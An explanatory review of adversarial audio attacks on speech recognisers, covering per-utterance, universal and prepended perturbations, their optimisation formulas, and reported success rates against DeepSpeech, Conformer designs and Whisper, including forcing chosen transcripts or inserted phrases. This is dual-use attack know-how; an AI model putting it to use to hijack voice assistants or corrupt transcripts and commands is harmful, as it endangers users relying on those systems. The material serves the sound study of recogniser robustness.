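# Universal and real-time predictive adversarial perturbations for speech recognition

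## Speech recognition attacks and the need to know the utterance in advance

A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns recorded or live speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation tools, live captions and meeting transcripts depend on one. An adversarial perturbation is a sound that someone computes from a recogniser's behaviour to change its transcript. Mixed into speech at low volume, it can make the recogniser output something else while the words stay clear to a human listener.

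Researchers describe two uses for such sounds. One is to disrupt somebody else's recogniser. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, imagine an attacker who plays a faint noise over a person talking to a speech recognition or translation system. The other is to shield one's own speech from eavesdropping software. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found perturbations that make a recogniser output nothing for a spoken sentence, which hides the sentence from automatic transcription but not from human listeners.

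Both uses require attacks on live speech. The classic per-utterance attack cannot do this because it computes a new perturbation for each recording, offline, from the whole recording. Later work found two ways around this. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound that the attacker computes in advance and that should work on any utterance. A predictive attack uses a generator that receives the speech so far and outputs a perturbation for speech still to come. The advantages and drawbacks of each depend on how recognisers produce text.

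### From waveform to text

A speech recogniser receives audio as a list of numbers called samples. At 16,000 samples per second, the rate used in much of this research, a three-second sentence has 48,000 samples. The recogniser cuts the list into short stretches called frames and computes the energy in each frequency band of each frame. A neural network called the encoder then turns the sequence of frames into a sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. Each vector describes the sound around one moment, though many encoders also use audio from well before and after it.

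The recogniser must still turn the $T$ vectors into a shorter string of letters or word pieces, without knowing which vector belongs to which letter. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) classify recognisers by how they handle this alignment. Three designs from their survey matter for the attacks.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives every frame a probability for each letter and for an extra "blank" symbol that stands for no letter. To read off the text, one merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. With an underscore for the blank, the labelling "hh_e_ll_lo" becomes "hello"; without the blank between the two runs of "l" it would become "helo". Many labellings collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text $C$ given the audio $X$ is a sum over all of them:

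$$P(C \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $A$ runs over the labellings that collapse to $C$, and $a_t$ is the label at frame $t$. The product relies on the design's strongest assumption, which is that, given the encoder's vectors, the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at any other. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, illustrates the problem with a recording of someone saying "triple A", for which "AAA" is also a valid transcript. Once the first letter is "A", the continuation "AA" should be far more likely than "riple A", but CTC cannot represent this. The assumption applies only to the output labels, and the encoder can still combine sound from different moments, so noise at one moment can affect the labels at another.

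An attention encoder-decoder instead generates text one token (a letter or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones and on the entire input. For each new token, it assigns a weight to every encoder vector and predicts from the weighted sum. It stops when it generates an end-of-sentence token. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015), often abbreviated LAS, presented an early version, and OpenAI's Whisper models have the same basic layout. Because the weights span the whole input, the basic form cannot output anything until the speech is over, though later variants restrict the weights to a local window so that they can run live.

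*Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) proposed the transducer as an extension of CTC. The transducer also generates text token by token, but in step with the audio. At each frame it either outputs a token and stays there, or outputs a blank and moves to the next frame. The choice depends on the current encoder vector and a second network's summary of the tokens so far. Transducers and CTC recognisers can both transcribe a person who is still talking, provided that the encoder needs only a little future audio. Graves's original encoder did not meet this condition because it read the recording in both directions.

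All three designs are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), with figures up to March 2026, lists 74 open models. Of these, 32 have a transformer decoder that writes token by token, 26 use CTC and 8 use a transducer, with hybrids counted twice. Another 12 pass the encoder's output to a large language model, which also writes token by token but was already trained on large amounts of text.

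In the token-by-token designs, a wrong token at the start becomes part of the input for every later token, so one error caused by an attacker can spread. CTC does not feed its outputs into later predictions. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) built one recogniser of each design around the same encoder architecture and found that a fixed sound misled some much more easily than others.

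### Counting errors

The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Suppose the reference is "test sentence" and the recogniser outputs "test sentense". One of the 13 characters (counting the space) is wrong, so the CER is 1/13, or about 0.08, while the WER is 0.5 because one of the two words is wrong.

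Carlini and Wagner use this misspelling to argue that merely making a transcript wrong does little for an attacker. An untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong transcript, therefore needs a threshold for how wrong the transcript must be. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, count a success only when the CER exceeds 0.5. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces an outcome that the attacker chose in advance, and Carlini and Wagner counted it as a failure if the transcript differed from the target phrase by even one character.

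Either rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can output more words than the speaker said. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the reference is the 13-word sentence "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said". Under an untargeted attack, the recogniser output 22 words, which take 16 edits to correct, giving a WER of 123%. Yet the output ends in "anything else he said". A transcript with a high error rate can still reveal part of a sentence, which matters to anyone hoping to shield a conversation.

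Studies also differ in the reference transcript they use. Neekhara and colleagues compare the transcript under attack with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean speech, so only changes caused by the perturbation count. Comparing with a human transcript also counts the recogniser's ordinary mistakes. This makes little difference for current models on standard English test sets. On the leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues, the best average WER is 5.42%, and Whisper Large v3 has 7.44%. The leaderboard removes punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardises numbers and spelling before scoring, so its figures are not directly comparable with scores calculated without these steps.

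### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The later work builds on Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack against Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knows the recogniser's architecture and weights. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how a small change to each sample of the waveform would affect the output.

Given a recording $x$ and a target phrase $t$, the task is to find the quietest perturbation $\delta$ for which the recogniser transcribes $x + \delta$ as exactly $t$. "Quiet" here refers to relative loudness, the peak level of the perturbation minus the peak level of the speech:

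$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| - 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

Negative values mean that the perturbation is quieter than the speech, and at −20 dB its peak is a tenth as high.

Gradient methods cope badly with the requirement that the transcript equal $t$, since a transcript either matches or does not. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to the target phrase. This quantity falls smoothly as the target becomes more likely. The problem then reads

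$$\text{minimise } |\delta|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $c$ sets how much weight the target phrase gets against the size of the perturbation, and $\tau$ is a ceiling on loudness. The ceiling starts high. Each time the search found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the ceiling and continued, and they stopped when no solution was left under it.

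The standard procedure for problems of this shape is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It repeats two moves: a small step in the direction that the gradient indicates, then a projection back into the set of allowed perturbations. When the limit is a maximum sample value $\varepsilon$, projecting just means clipping:

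$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\, t)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the target phrase and $\alpha$ is the step size. An untargeted attack steps in the opposite direction, to raise the loss for the correct transcript. Carlini and Wagner also combined gradient steps with a hard limit on loudness, but they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and their limit shrank during the optimisation.

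Making a speech recognizer output a chosen phrase takes many steps, and the full attack allowed up to 5,000. A single step in the gradient's direction could make a transcript wrong, but it could not produce the chosen phrase because the loss dropped at first and then levelled off.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and gave each ten incorrect target phrases. With 5,000 steps, the attack succeeded every time. The perturbation's average relative loudness was −31 dB, a peak about one thirty-fifth that of the speech, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In 95% of cases it was between −15 and −45 dB. A refined loss lowered the average to −38 dB, but with a guarantee only for recognisers that take the most probable label at each frame. Silence was the easiest target, with less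 than −45 dB enough to make any phrase be transcribed as silence. They could also make clips of classical music be transcribed as sentences, at an average of −20 dB and with 20,000 steps.

These perturbations were also brittle. A little random noise could undo the basic version. Perturbations that withstood such noise had to be about 10 dB louder, and those that withstood MP3 compression had to be about 15 dB louder. None worked after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone, so the perfect success rate applies only to audio files that go straight into the recogniser.

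Carlini and Wagner report that each example took about an hour to compute on one graphics card of the time, or a few minutes each when they ran ten together. Gong and colleagues repeat the one-hour figure. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) gives several hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack and its early successors, which is hard to reconcile with the original report. Even the shortest of these times is far longer than the few seconds a spoken sentence lasts.

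### What the attack demands of live speech

An attacker who tried to use this method on live speech would not know the words in advance, would have no time to optimise the perturbation after hearing them, and would have to align it with the speech.

The attacker must know the exact audio samples of the recording, not just the words, because a speaker who repeats a sentence produces different samples. Lu and colleagues optimised five perturbations, each on a single utterance, to make an attention encoder-decoder output an empty transcript, and then added them to other utterances. The perturbations worked on only 0.7% of the standard test set and 2.7% of a harder one, even though this model was the most easily misled of the three recognisers they tested.

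Better hardware can reduce the time needed to compute an attack. An attacker with a fast enough machine could in principle finish optimising moments after a sentence ends, but by then the recogniser has already received the sentence. Gong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between observing and acting. An attacker who waits to hear more of the utterance has less of it left to alter, and none once it ends.

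Even if a speaker reproduced a known recording exactly, the attacker would still have to align the perturbation with the speech. The attack computes each value $\delta_i$ for one sample $x_i$. At 16,000 samples per second, a sample lasts a sixteenth of a millisecond, in which sound travels about two centimetres through air. Nobody can time a loudspeaker that precisely to a person who is about to speak. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, list sample-level synchronisation among the main limits of the early attacks, along with the need to craft each perturbation for one utterance and to lay it over the whole signal.

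A universal perturbation is prepared before anyone speaks, so the attacker does not need to know the words in advance or run an optimisation during the speech. An additive perturbation, which plays at the same time as the speech, may still have to start when the speech does. Liu and colleagues therefore class the first universal perturbation for speech, from Neekhara and colleagues, as universal but not synchronisation-free. A prepended perturbation plays before the speech and leaves the speech itself unchanged, so it does not need to align with individual samples. Predictive attacks use the words already spoken and replace the long optimisation with a quick pass through a trained network. They must target speech far enough ahead to allow time for recording, computing and playing.

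### Universal perturbations in image recognition

Carlini and Wagner left it as an open question whether a single perturbation could work on any audio. The precedent they had in mind was for images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looked for one pattern $v$ that changes a classifier's label for most natural images while staying too faint to notice. Formally, the size of $v$ must not exceed a bound $\xi$, and the label of $x+v$ must differ from the label of $x$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the share of images that the attacker is willing to miss. The algorithm goes through a set of sample images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would, then projects the result back within the bound. It makes several passes until the pattern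 fools enough of the set. With 10,000 sample images and a limit of 10 on the change to any pixel value (the average image peaks at around 250), the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even 500 sample images, fewer than the number of categories, gave a pattern that fooled one network on over 30% of unseen images. The patterns also showed considerable transfer, meaning success against a recogniser that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. The pattern computed for the network VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than half of the images.

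Most of the images were misclassified into a few dominant categories, which the researchers had not picked. Their pattern worked on nearly every image, but they could not choose which wrong label the classifier would output. That may not matter for an image classifier, because any change of label is a complete error. But a transcript is a long sequence, and as Lu and colleagues point out, it can contain many errors and still preserve much of what the speaker said.

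## Experiments with one fixed perturbation that disrupts any utterance

Neekhara and colleagues were the first to carry the universal perturbation over from images to transcription. Write $C(x)$ for the recogniser's transcript of a recording $x$. They looked for a single perturbation $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_\infty < \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_x\big(\mathrm{CER}(C(x),\, C(x+v)) > 0.5\big) \ge p$$

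The condition on the left caps the perturbation's largest sample value at $\varepsilon$. The condition on the right requires the CER to exceed 0.5 for at least a share $p$ of all utterances. The 0.5 threshold is a proxy for their stated aim, a transcript that nobody can understand or use to work out the original words. Both transcripts come from the recogniser, so the attacker needs a collection of recordings but no human transcripts.

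### The loop over training clips

The outer loop is the same as in the image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that it tests the CER instead of checking for a changed label. It starts from silence ($v = 0$). For each training clip $x_i$ whose CER is not yet above 0.5, an inner search looks for the smallest extra perturbation $r$ that raises the CER above 0.5. The loop then adds $r$ to $v$ and clips the sum to the bound $\varepsilon$. After each pass, the algorithm measures the success rate on a separate set of clips and stops once the rate reaches $p$. One pass is rarely enough, because an addition that helps with one clip can spoil the effect on an earlier one.

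### Why the image method did not carry over

The inner search is where speech departs from images. The image algorithm used a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had designed for classifiers. A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score, here called $\hat{k}$. If the scores were linear functions of the pixels, the boundary between $\hat{k}$ and any other class would be flat, and the distance from the image to it would be

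$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_{\hat{k}}(x)|}{\|w_k - w_{\hat{k}}\|_2}$$

where $w_k$ is the gradient of the score for class $k$. DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class and moves the image straight to the nearest boundary. Real networks are not linear, so it works with a linear approximation around the current image, takes the step, approximates again, and stops when the label changes.

This requires a manageable list of classes, each with its own score, and a single boundary that the perturbation must cross to succeed. Speech recognition has neither, because nobody can list all possible transcripts and, as Neekhara and colleagues point out, the recogniser has decision boundaries at every audio frame. Crossing one of these may change a letter or leave the transcript as it was. In the labelling "hh_e_ll_lo", for example, replacing the second "h" with a blank still gives "hello". A CER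 above 0.5 usually means crossing many boundaries at once. The CER also has no useful gradient, because it changes in whole-character steps.

They therefore solved a smoother problem:

$$\text{minimise } J(r) = c\,\|r\|^2 - \text{CTC-Loss}\big(x_i + v + r,\; C(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|v + r\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Because of the minus sign, minimising $J$ raises the CTC loss, which makes the original transcript less likely. The term $c\,\|r\|^2$ penalises large perturbations. Carlini and Wagner had lowered the same loss for a phrase of their choice, but this formula does not determine what the recogniser writes in place of the original words.

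The search updates $r$ with the same clipped sign-gradient steps as projected gradient descent, and the clipping keeps $v + r$ within the bound. Since the sign discards the gradient's size, each step moves every sample by the same amount $\alpha$. Neekhara and colleagues set $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 5$, so a sample could go from zero to their tightest bound, $\varepsilon = 100$, in 20 steps. The search on an audio clip stops as soon as the clip's CER passes 0.5.

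### Results on DeepSpeech

Neekhara and colleagues attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, as Carlini and Wagner had. They trained the perturbation on 5,000 clips drawn at random from Common Voice, which then held about 400,000 English recordings (582 hours), and tested it on a large set of clips not used in training. The perturbation was 150,000 samples long, a little over 9 seconds, and they cut it or padded the end with zeros to match the length of each clip. Common Voice recordings averaged about 5 seconds, so the perturbation usually covered the whole utterance.

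| Bound $\varepsilon$ | Mean relative loudness | Success rate | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 0.64 |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 0.82 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 0.95 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 1.11 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 1.07 |

At −32 dB, the peak of the perturbation is about one fortieth of the peak of the speech. The success rate on the training clips was never more than three percentage points higher than on the unseen clips, so the perturbation generalised to new utterances. It also worked, though less often, on a recogniser with a different architecture.

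Making the perturbation louder than −32 dB did not raise the success rate. Neekhara and colleagues do not explain this plateau. Some clips may resist any fixed perturbation at these levels. Alternatively, the stopping rule may have caused the plateau, because the algorithm stops once the success rate reaches $p$, whose value they do not report. If $p$ was around 90%, the algorithm would have stopped there even if a higher rate was possible.

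To check whether any noise would have the same effect, they added uniform random noise with the same maximum sample value. It succeeded far less often, so the perturbation's shape matters, not just its level. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj report a similar gap for per-utterance attacks on OpenAI's Whisper models. Optimised noise 40 dB below the speech raised the WER by 35 to 89 percentage points, depending on the model. Under white noise, Whisper did considerably better than a recogniser trained on much less data, but under optimised noise a Whisper model of similar size did about as badly as that recogniser.

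The DeepSpeech study reports the same success rate, 80.47% at $\varepsilon = 200$, for a perturbation trained on 5,000 clips (in the table) and for one trained on 1,000 (in the text). The extra 4,000 clips could have made no difference, but an error seems more likely, so it is unclear how much data the attack needs. In the comparison with random noise, the text gives a success rate of 65% at $\varepsilon = 100$, while the table gives 56.13% for unseen clips and 57.46% for training clips. Neither discrepancy threatens the main result, but the success rate of the quietest perturbation is uncertain by about nine percentage points.

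Neekhara and colleagues always started the perturbation at the first sample of the file. They did not test a later start or play the sound through a loudspeaker, so the experiment does not show whether the perturbation must start together with the speech.

### The penalty method of Abdoli and colleagues

*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) optimises the perturbation over a whole batch of clips at once, to fix a weakness in building it clip by clip. The clip-by-clip loop skips every clip that the current perturbation already fools. It therefore cannot make the perturbation slightly louder in exchange for a higher success rate, and it does poorly when the attacker has few clips.

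They start from the problem of finding the quietest $v$ for which a classifier gives every clip $x_i$ a label other than its true class $y_i$. "Quiet" here means a low sound pressure level, $\mathrm{SPL}(v)$, which they compute from the average power of the perturbation and not from its peak. They then turn the requirement about labels into a penalty:

$$L = \mathrm{SPL}(v) + c \cdot G, \qquad G = \max\Big(f_{y_i}(x_i+v) - \max_{j \ne y_i} f_j(x_i+v),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

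The difference inside $G$ is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive as long as the classifier is right. Once another class leads by $\kappa$, the penalty stops falling, and only lowering the loudness reduces the objective further. A change of variables keeps every sample of the perturbed clip in the valid range. At each iteration the algorithm sums the gradients over a batch of clips (100 in the experiments on environmental sounds) and updates the shared perturbation with Adam. It stops when the attack succeeds on 90% of the training clips or after 100 iterations.

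Abdoli and colleagues also offer a proof that the method converges to a solution of the original problem. Let $v^*$ be the quietest perturbation that fools the classifier on every clip. The penalty is zero there. If the $k$-th perturbation $v^k$ minimises $L$, with $G^k$ as its penalty, then

$$\mathrm{SPL}(v^*) \;\ge\; \mathrm{SPL}(v^k) + c \cdot G^k \;\ge\; \mathrm{SPL}(v^k)$$

No $v^k$ is louder than $v^*$, and the limit of the sequence is no louder either. If that limit also fools the classifier on every clip, it is a solution.

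The proof assumes that each $v^k$ is a true minimum of $L$, which gradient steps on a neural network cannot guarantee. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theorem comes from convex optimisation, that neural networks are not convex, and that the proof requires $\kappa = 0$. They set $\kappa$ to 40 in most of their untargeted experiments, so the penalty can be negative and the second inequality fails. The proof also assumes that the limit fools the classifier. Textbook versions ensure this by letting $c$ grow without bound, but Abdoli and colleagues fixed it at 0.2 for untargeted attacks.

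The theorem shows only that if a perfect optimiser found a successful perturbation, it would be the quietest one. It does not establish that a universal perturbation exists for a given network or that Adam will find it, and it does not apply to clips outside the training set.

The evidence for those points comes from experiments on sound classifiers, which give each clip one label. Five of the networks sorted environmental sounds into ten classes, and a sixth recognised one-word commands. With 1,000 training clips, the penalty method changed the labels of 83.1% to 91.9% of unseen environmental sounds, compared with 41.2% to 88.6% for the clip-by-clip loop. The gap was small on the spoken commands, at 87.5% for the penalty method and 83.4% for the loop. A perturbation trained on one clip still fooled one of the sound classifiers about 70% of the time.

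None of these networks transcribes sentences, and the penalty $G$ would not work on one that does, because it compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes and so needs a score for every class. The same requirement ruled out DeepFool, but optimising over many clips together does not depend on classes.

### The attack on three recogniser designs

Lu and colleagues ran an untargeted universal attack on recognisers that transcribe full sentences. They describe it as an implementation of Neekhara and colleagues' method, but the objective they give is the loss against human transcripts, summed over the whole training set. They chose the loss to suit each recogniser's design. They trained a 4-second perturbation on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

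| Recogniser | WER on clean speech (standard / harder test set) | WER under attack (standard / harder test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention encoder-decoder | 4.9% / 7.9% | 76.0% / 100.5% |
| Transducer | 2.6% / 6.4% | 87.5% / 100.6% |
| CTC | 3.6% / 8.7% | 106.1% / 121.2% |

A fixed sound can therefore disrupt all three designs, so the result on DeepSpeech was not peculiar to that old model. The CTC recogniser had the highest error rates even though it best resisted attempts to impose a chosen transcript, so causing errors is evidently a different problem from producing a particular transcript.

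These error rates do not show how well a quiet perturbation would work, because Lu and colleagues were not trying to keep theirs inconspicuous. In most of their experiments they let the perturbation use the full range of 16-bit audio, and they do not report its loudness for the untargeted attack.

They also doubted that the figures meant much, since misspellings and inserted words can raise the WER while much of the text survives, so they concentrated on targeted attacks. They report that the original wording often survives, as in their example with a WER of 123%, but do not count the cases.

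The length of the perturbation may explain part of this. A 4-second sound that starts with the utterance does not cover the end of a longer utterance, and the longest run of surviving words in the example is at the end. A perturbation as long as the one Neekhara and colleagues used might have covered those words.

### What a CER above 0.5 guarantees

Lu and colleagues made their objection about the WER, but it applies to the CER threshold as well. Suppose the original transcript has $N$ characters, and that turning it into the transcript under attack takes $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions. Then

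$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}, \qquad \text{share of the original that survives} = 1 - \frac{S + D}{N}$$

Insertions raise the CER without removing anything the speaker said. A CER above 0.5 therefore guarantees only that the share of original characters that survive is below $0.5 + I/N$, where $I$ is the number of inserted characters and $N$ is the number of characters in the original. If the recogniser inserts nothing, less than half of the original survives, which is a reasonable standard for disruption. But if the inserted text is more than half as long as the original, the recogniser could transcribe the whole sentence correctly and the attack would still count as successful.

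The example from Lu and colleagues passes the test on length alone. The original has 72 characters, including spaces, and the transcript under attack has 118. Turning the first into the second takes at least 46 insertions, so the CER is at least 0.64 whatever the words are. Yet the transcript under attack keeps 6 of the 13 original words in their original order.

Neekhara and colleagues do not report how much of the original text survived. In the setting with the highest success rate, 89.1%, the mean CER was 1.11. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed $N$, so the inserted characters averaged at least 11% of the length of the original. Some of the successes may therefore be transcripts that a reader could still partly use, though the mean does not show how many.

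The threshold can also miss serious errors. If "do not transfer the money" becomes "do transfer the money", the CER is only 0.16 and the attack counts as a failure. That is correct when the goal is to shield a private conversation, since nearly everything is still readable, but someone trying to corrupt a record or a command would count it as a success. The success rate is best read as the share of transcripts with a large amount of error, some of which may still be understandable.

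### The same approach on newer recognisers

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, still count an attack as successful when the CER is at least 0.5. By that measure, one additive perturbation trained on 500 clips succeeded on every test clip with Whisper-small. They trained it to push all utterances towards one fixed phrase, but accepted any sufficiently wrong transcript. They chose this method because they found that it gave steadier gradients and a perturbation that worked better on other recognisers than simply raising the loss for the original words.

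The perturbation was loud, with about five times the power of the speech. Some of that power may have been needed because the same sound also had to make speaker-recognition systems accept a false identity, but Sun and colleagues attribute most of it to the difficulty of disrupting the speech recogniser. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, also conclude that universal perturbations have so far had to be large. They include the DeepSpeech perturbation among those that leave harsh noise, whereas Neekhara and colleagues called it "quasi-imperceptible".

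Raising the loss for the original transcript also appears to stop working on some larger models. Liu and colleagues tried it with a half-second sound placed before the speech. The WER reached 0.99 on Whisper-medium but only 0.16 on Whisper Large v3 and 0.08 on its faster "turbo" version. Their explanation is that the original transcript is different for every utterance, so the search has no consistent direction to follow. When they instead pushed the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their values on clean speech, the WER rose above 1.0 on both of the larger models. Disrupting speech is harder with a prepended sound than with an additive one, because a prepended sound never overlaps the words. The original method might therefore work better on these models with a sound that plays during the speech.

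## Experiments with one fixed perturbation that forces a chosen transcript

Lu and colleagues focused on targeted attacks because untargeted ones can leave much of a sentence readable. They asked whether one fixed sound could make a recogniser output the same short text, such as "thank you", whatever the speaker says. A successful targeted attack leaves none of the original sentence in the transcript, but it is much harder to achieve because the sound has to add the chosen words and remove all the spoken ones.

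### One target text for a whole corpus

For a target text $y'$, Lu and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \ell\big(\mathcal{T}(\delta, x),\, y'\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of recordings, $\mathcal{T}(\delta, x)$ is the recording $x$ with the perturbation $\delta$ applied, and $\ell$ is the recogniser's training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of $y'$ given the audio. The target is the same for every recording, so the attacker does not need transcripts of the recordings, but each new target text requires a new perturbation.

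They tried two ways of applying the sound. If the speech has $n$ samples and the perturbation has $m$, with $m < n$, the additive form is

$$\mathcal{T}(\delta, x) = [\,x_1 + \delta_1,\; \dots,\; x_m + \delta_m,\; x_{m+1},\; \dots,\; x_n\,]$$

and the prepended form is

$$\mathcal{T}(\delta, x) = [\,\delta_1,\; \dots,\; \delta_m,\; x_1,\; \dots,\; x_n\,]$$

Every perturbation lasted 4 seconds. Lu and colleagues trained on LibriSpeech's 281,241 training utterances, which total about 960 hours. The utterances averaged about 12 seconds, so an additive perturbation covered only the first third of a typical one. The team tested on the 2,620 utterances in the standard test set and the 2,939 in the harder one, and counted a success only when the transcript exactly matched the target.

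All three recognisers used a 16-layer Conformer encoder, which combines convolution with self-attention. The attention encoder-decoder and the transducer also had the same kind of recurrent decoder, while the CTC recogniser had a single projection layer instead. All three were small, with roughly 10 million parameters each. Comparing them therefore nearly isolates the effect of the output design, although they were trained separately and differed in accuracy.

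These are the results for the target "thank you" on the standard test set:

| Recogniser | Additive: success | Additive: relative loudness | Prepended: success | Prepended: relative loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention encoder-decoder | 98.7% | −0.6 dB | 99.9% | −23.5 dB |
| Transducer | 1.9% | +6.0 dB | 35.7% | −0.2 dB |
| CTC | 0% | +6.0 dB | 0% | −0.3 dB |

Results on the harder test set were nearly the same. An empty transcript was an easier target for the transducer: the additive sound succeeded 14.7% of the time and the prepended one 41.2%. The rates for CTC were 3.3% and 1.3%, even though an untargeted sound had raised the same recogniser's WER above 100%.

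Training on many utterances was essential. The perturbations that Lu and colleagues fitted to single utterances almost never worked on other utterances. The perturbation trained on the whole corpus, with the same recogniser, empty target and additive form, succeeded 99.4% of the time.

### How each design arrives at an empty transcript

The empty transcript is the simplest target for comparing the designs. In an attention encoder-decoder, its probability is a single factor:

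$$P(\varnothing \mid X) = P(\text{end} \mid X)$$

The perturbation only has to make the decoder generate the end-of-sentence token first. Decoding then stops, so the rest of the recording can no longer affect the transcript. For the target "thank you", the perturbation has to force a few more tokens before the end-of-sentence token, which again stops decoding.

Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one attacked utterance. The weights stayed on the opening, where the perturbation was, while the decoder generated the target transcript and the end token. The decoder skipped the remaining frames. This explains how a 4-second perturbation could work on utterances several times as long.

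With CTC, the empty transcript requires a blank at every frame:

$$P(\varnothing \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{blank} \mid h_t)$$

If the recogniser picks the most probable label at each frame, the attack can fail because a letter or word piece beats the blank in a single frame. A 4-second additive sound on a 12-second utterance leaves 8 seconds of clean speech, and the perturbation would have to make the recogniser output blanks for all of those frames without overlapping them. A prepended sound would have to do this for the whole utterance.

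Lu and colleagues attribute CTC's resistance to prepended sounds to its independence assumption. That can only be part of the explanation, because a perturbation could still act through the encoder, whose self-attention lets the vector at second ten depend on the sound at second one. In practice, prepended audio seems to have little effect through the encoder. When Lu and colleagues put 4 seconds of silence before each utterance, the CTC recogniser's WER stayed at 3.6%, while the transducer's rose from 2.6% to 4.5% and the attention model's from 4.9% to 11.9%. Silence therefore affects the three designs in the same order as the attack does.

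Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from newer CTC models. They trained prepended sounds to make the transcript begin with "Give me a wrong answer" and continue with the speaker's words. This worked for 94.2% to 99.9% of test utterances on five CTC recognisers, and the rest of the transcript hardly changed, with a WER of 1% to 4% against the transcript of the clean speech. They report replacing the whole transcript only for models that generate text token by token, including Whisper. A prepended sound can evidently make a CTC recogniser add a phrase but does not stop it from transcribing the speech that follows. Lu and colleagues' exact-match rule would count every such transcript as a failure, so their 0% success rate does not show that the prepended sound had no effect.

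The transducer lies in between. It also needs a blank at every frame to output nothing, but the text so far affects the probability of each blank:

$$P(\varnothing \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{blank} \mid h_t,\ \text{nothing written yet})$$

The model behaved much like CTC against the additive sound. The attack succeeded far less often once an utterance was longer than the 4-second perturbation, because the model still produced words from the clean frames after it. With the prepended sound, the attack succeeded almost equally often on short and long utterances. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two forms exploit different weaknesses, and that the prepended sound puts the decoder's recurrent network into a bad state, which then disrupts the alignment between audio and text.

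Lu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it needs a qualification when the target is an empty transcript. The recurrent network in a transducer receives only the tokens output so far. A successful attack produces none, so the network stays in its starting state. The perturbation must therefore act first through the encoder, by making the recogniser miss the opening words. The recogniser then receives the middle of a sentence while its transcript is still empty. That combination would have been rare in training, and the recogniser may keep outputting blanks. This would explain why the length of the utterance made so little difference, but Lu and colleagues did not test it.

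The attention model was also the least accurate of the three on the standard test set, where silence alone more than doubled its WER. Some of its weakness could have come from that particular network. But Liu and colleagues used prepended sounds to force exact transcripts on eight much newer token-by-token models, with success rates of 83.9% to 99.6%, so the design itself seems to be vulnerable.

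### Longer targets

Lu and colleagues then varied the target text, using the easiest combination, a prepended sound against the attention model.

| Target | Relative loudness | Success, standard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript | −30.9 dB | 99.5% |
| "hello" | −23.6 dB | 99.8% |
| "thank you" | −23.5 dB | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | −11.3 dB | 95.7% |
| "to be or not to be" | −18.1 dB | 66.9% |

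Adding "that is the question" to the last target cut the success rate to 1.6%. A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never worked. Rare words also made a target harder to force. "Carpe diem" has only two words, but it needed a much louder sound than "thank you" and still did a little worse.

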